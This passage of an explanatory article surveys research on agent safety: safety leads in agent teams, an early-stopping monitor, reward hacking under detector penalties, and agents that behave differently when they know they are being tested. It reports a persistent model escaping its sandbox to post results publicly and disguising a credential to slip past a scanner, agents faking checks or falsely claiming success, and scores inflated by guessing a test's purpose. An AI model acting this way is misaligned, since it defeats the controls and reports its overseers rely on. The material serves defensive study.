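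### Putting one agent in charge of safety

A team of agents can miss a necessary check because each agent stays within its own part of the job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs per model in each arrangement.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts.

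Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 for the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points.

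Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the teams. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

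The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

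An AI model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the benefit of a safety lead, but only 6% of the benefit of the document. The lead seems to have helped by making sure somebody ran this test and acted on the results, while the document probably made agents more cautious in general. These percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the benefit, because the researchers randomly assigned the team arrangements but not the behaviours.

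The safety lead alone made almost no difference in the news task, which is a reason for caution about relying on it. Combining a lead with a document was more reliable but involved trade-offs, because the goals conflicted in both tasks. A sepsis program that caught more cases generally treated more patients and spent more money.

### When stopping early is right

Most of these remedies push agents to do more work, but some runs will fail however long they continue. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small external monitor, rather than the coding agent itself, to recognise such runs and end them. The monitor reads the agent's three most recent actions and their results at step 5 and every third step after that. It ends the run if it estimates a risk of failure above a threshold, which the researchers set so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of the successful runs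 in a calibration set.

They tested it on two agents and two collections of coding problems, SWE-bench Verified and the more expensive SWE-bench Pro.

| Problems and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 27.8% | 43.5% |
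| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 8.4% | 19.8% |

A version of the monitor based on a different small model saved 48.1% in the last setting, but it stopped 16.8% of the successful runs.

Let g be the share of the agent's running cost that the monitor saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs that it stops. The cost per solved task falls only if

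g > m + r

A more accurate monitor can still cost more than it saves. Among monitors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones. It saved 16.0% of the running cost but added 44.9% in fees, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

Cost per solved task also leaves out the value of the solutions that the monitor prevents. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded and saved about 45% of total spending. If nobody reruns the stopped tasks, this is worthwhile only when a solution is worth less than about 1.6 times its usual cost without the monitor. On Verified, the limit is about 5.5 times the usual cost of about 9 cents, or about 50 cents per solution. Most software companies would value a working bug fix more highly. Early stopping makes more sense when runs are expensive, or when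 someone can restart the task or give it to a stronger agent.

When StopLoss ends a run, the work is clearly unfinished, unlike in the early stops that Greenblatt saw. A company that knows its database move was abandoned can keep the old server running, but it won't know to do this if the agent stops halfway and reports success.

### The risks of persistence

An agent that does not give up can cause a different kind of harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around the restriction.

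In one case, a persistent model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment so that it could post results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post them only internally. In another, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. Tests designed for shorter tasks hadn't revealed these problems. Earlier models' habit of giving up had been an accidental safeguard, and a short test might end before a persistent model finds a way around a restriction.

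OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would never approve.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions, and those it missed were low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results come from the company itself and cover one model. OpenAI published them on 20 July, the day before it acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the results don't show that the wider problem was under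 control.

Given these incidents, a block on ending the run should also accept an honest statement that the agent couldn't do a required check, and then pass the decision to a person. Suppose the harness won't let the database agent finish until a restore test has passed, but the spare machine is unavailable. An agent with no other way to finish has a reason to fake the test or to use a machine without permission. If it could report the problem instead, the company would at least know that the job was unfinished.

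### When a model learns to satisfy the check

All these remedies depend on some kind of check, and a model trained against a check may learn to satisfy it without doing the work. Greenblatt's stop hook failed this way when the model printed the required statement even though it was false. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) simulates how training could produce the same result. In the simulation, a developer rewards a coding agent for passing tests, but some of the tasks have no solution. When the developer penalises the cheating it detects, almost all the work becomes honest at first. Later, concealed cheating spreads on the tasks the agent can't solve, while the training monitor continues to report success.

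The outcome was better when the developer scored solutions on hidden tests and also rewarded correct reports that a task couldn't be solved. Concealed cheating still spread at first, but the agent gradually switched to honest reports because they earned more reward.

The database example shows why the two measures work well together. With d = 0.1, an agent that can't finish earns 0.9 on average by falsely claiming success, so an honest admission has to earn more than that. Such a large reward would tempt agents to give up on jobs they could finish. If finishing reduces the agent's net reward by 0.15, to 0.85, the agent earns more from a false excuse unless the developer checks at least one excuse in 18. If better tests raise d to 0.5, an admission needs to earn only slightly more than 0.5, and finishing the job earns more than a false excuse.

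A penalty can also make a model stop giving solutions. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares penalties from two detectors of cheating in coding tasks, one trained on the model's behaviour and one based on self-reports. Late in training, cheating made up 0.1% of passing solutions with the behaviour-based detector and 1.6% with the self-report detector. The self-report penalty also reduced the number of honest solutions, because some models stopped submitting any. This side effect disappeared when the researchers refitted the self-report detector on more complete data, so the penalty doesn't inevitably cause it. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate could still have mistaken the loss of solutions for an improvement.

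Safety test scores can understate or overstate how safely a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered its score. A higher score after training could therefore mean that a model has become better at guessing the test's purpose.

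Stronger evidence would come from real work and from a check that was not used in training. The database company could randomly assign jobs to the old and new versions of its agent. Some weeks later, its staff could try to restore every backup and compare each agent's reports with its logs. If the old version left 10% of backups untested, the company would need about 435 jobs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%.

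The company should also record how long each job took, how many checks were unnecessary, how often the agent exceeded its permissions and how many jobs it handed back unfinished. An agent could reduce its omissions by checking everything several times or refusing difficult jobs. If the agent tested more of the backups that needed testing, while its time, refusals and unauthorised actions stayed about the same, the company would have good reason to think the correction had worked.
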